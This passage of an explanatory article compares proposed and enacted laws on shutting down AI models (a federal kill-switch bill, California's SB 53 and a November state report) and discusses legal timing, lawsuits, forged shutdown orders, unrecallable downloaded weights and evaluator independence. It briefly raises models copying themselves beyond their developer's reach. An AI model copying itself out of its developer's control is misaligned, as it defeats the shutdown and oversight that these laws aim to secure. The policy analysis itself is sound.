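| AI Kill Switch Act, a bill | Yes, for the largest companies | Only if the Secretary's rule adds drills; the government checks after an order | The Department of Homeland Security, after an order | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order; no penalty for defects fixed in 30 days |
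| California's SB 53, in force | No | No | The public sees the company's plan | A fine if the company breaks its own plan |
| California's November report, a proposal | Yes | Yes, with an independent check | The evaluator and the state | A court could restrict further development |

None of the November proposals is law. Jefferson Public Radio reports that legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with them on "real shutdown authority". But an ordinary law passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028, according to Wiblin. An urgency measure would take effect as soon as the governor signed it, but would need a two-thirds vote in both houses. A bill passed in a special session would need only a simple majority and would take effect about three months after the session ended.

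Companies might also sue. Wiblin expects them to argue that the rules restrict free speech, that California is regulating beyond its borders, or that the shutdown power denies them due process. The due process argument arises because an order would take effect before a court had heard the company. UA.News reports that developers could challenge an order and ask for a temporary injunction, which partly answers that argument.

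### Would a mandatory stop do more harm than good?

Shutting down a widely used model interrupts every service that depends on it, and a mistaken order causes that disruption with no benefit. In June, Anthropic objected that other public models had comparable abilities and that nobody had shown any harm. According to Perez, it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

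Supporters reply that officials would seldom need to shut everything down. The federal bill directs the Secretary to consider milder measures and the risk to critical infrastructure. UA.News reports that the California proposal would have officials use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger has passed. The state's emergency office would investigate after every order and update its guidance.

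This is a good reply if the milder measures work, but in June Anthropic had none that would cut off only its foreign users. If a law makes companies test only a full shutdown, officials may discover in an emergency that nothing milder is available. Companies should therefore have to test each measure that officials might order, including returning to an earlier version and suspending a single group of accounts.

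An emergency stop is also a target for attackers, because anyone who can use it or forge an order to use it can shut down a service with millions of users. If governments can order a shutdown, attackers could impersonate officials, and company staff may have only minutes to decide whether a message is genuine. According to Wiblin, California addresses the risk by making companies test whether outsiders can reach the shutdown controls.

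Those tests should include people as well as software. An evaluator could send the night shift a forged government order to stop the system and see whether anyone carries it out, then send a genuine one and time the response. If staff confirm every order by calling the government back on a known number, forgery becomes harder, but genuine stops take longer. Companies and officials can reduce the delay by agreeing in advance on how to authenticate orders and practising the procedure.

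The third difficulty has no complete solution, because a developer can shut down the copies of a model that it runs but can't recall weights that other people have downloaded. The final text of SB 1047 limited a full shutdown to training and to copies that the developer controlled. According to Al Bayan, California's November report acknowledges that models already running on independent servers are hard to disable. The federal bill covers companies that offer a model as a hosted service or something similar, so it may not cover a developer that only publishes weights.

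Supporters can fairly reply that a stop is still worth having for the copies it reaches, and that companies can test whether a model can copy itself before it does so. Perez would go further by requiring a stop at every place where someone can halt an agentic system, and by letting authorities order interruptions at the infrastructure that systems run on. Perez also proposes a second layer of law with safeguards in case those stops fail too.

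Infrastructure orders would help stop copies at cooperative cloud companies, but not a copy on a private computer in a country that ignores such orders. A test result should therefore list the copies it covers. The claim that a company can stop a model means much less if thousands of strangers have downloaded it than if it runs only on the company's own servers.

The last dispute is about the evaluators, because AI companies choose and pay many of the outsiders who test their models, or at least control their access. At a California Senate hearing, Rif Saurous of METR said auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that the developers keep working with them. His account is unusually good evidence of the problem because METR itself evaluates models for these companies. An evaluator whose next contract depends on a company may hesitate to report that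 the company's emergency stop failed a test.

The November report recommends that the state license evaluators and revoke the licences of any that lose their independence or lack the necessary skills. It also suggests considering having officials assign evaluators to companies, Jefferson Public Radio reports. This would remove much of the commercial pressure on evaluators, because a company could not replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one. Evaluators would still need the company's staff to explain how the emergency stop works, and staff could be slow to help.

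Assigning evaluators also requires having enough of them, and Wiblin concedes that there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every developer in depth. If there were only two or three, the state might be reluctant to revoke an evaluator's licence. It could at least measure how good they are, much as the retailer tests its clerks by planting bad refunds. A developer would hide a known fault in a copy of its stop, tell the state but not the evaluator, and check whether the evaluator found it.
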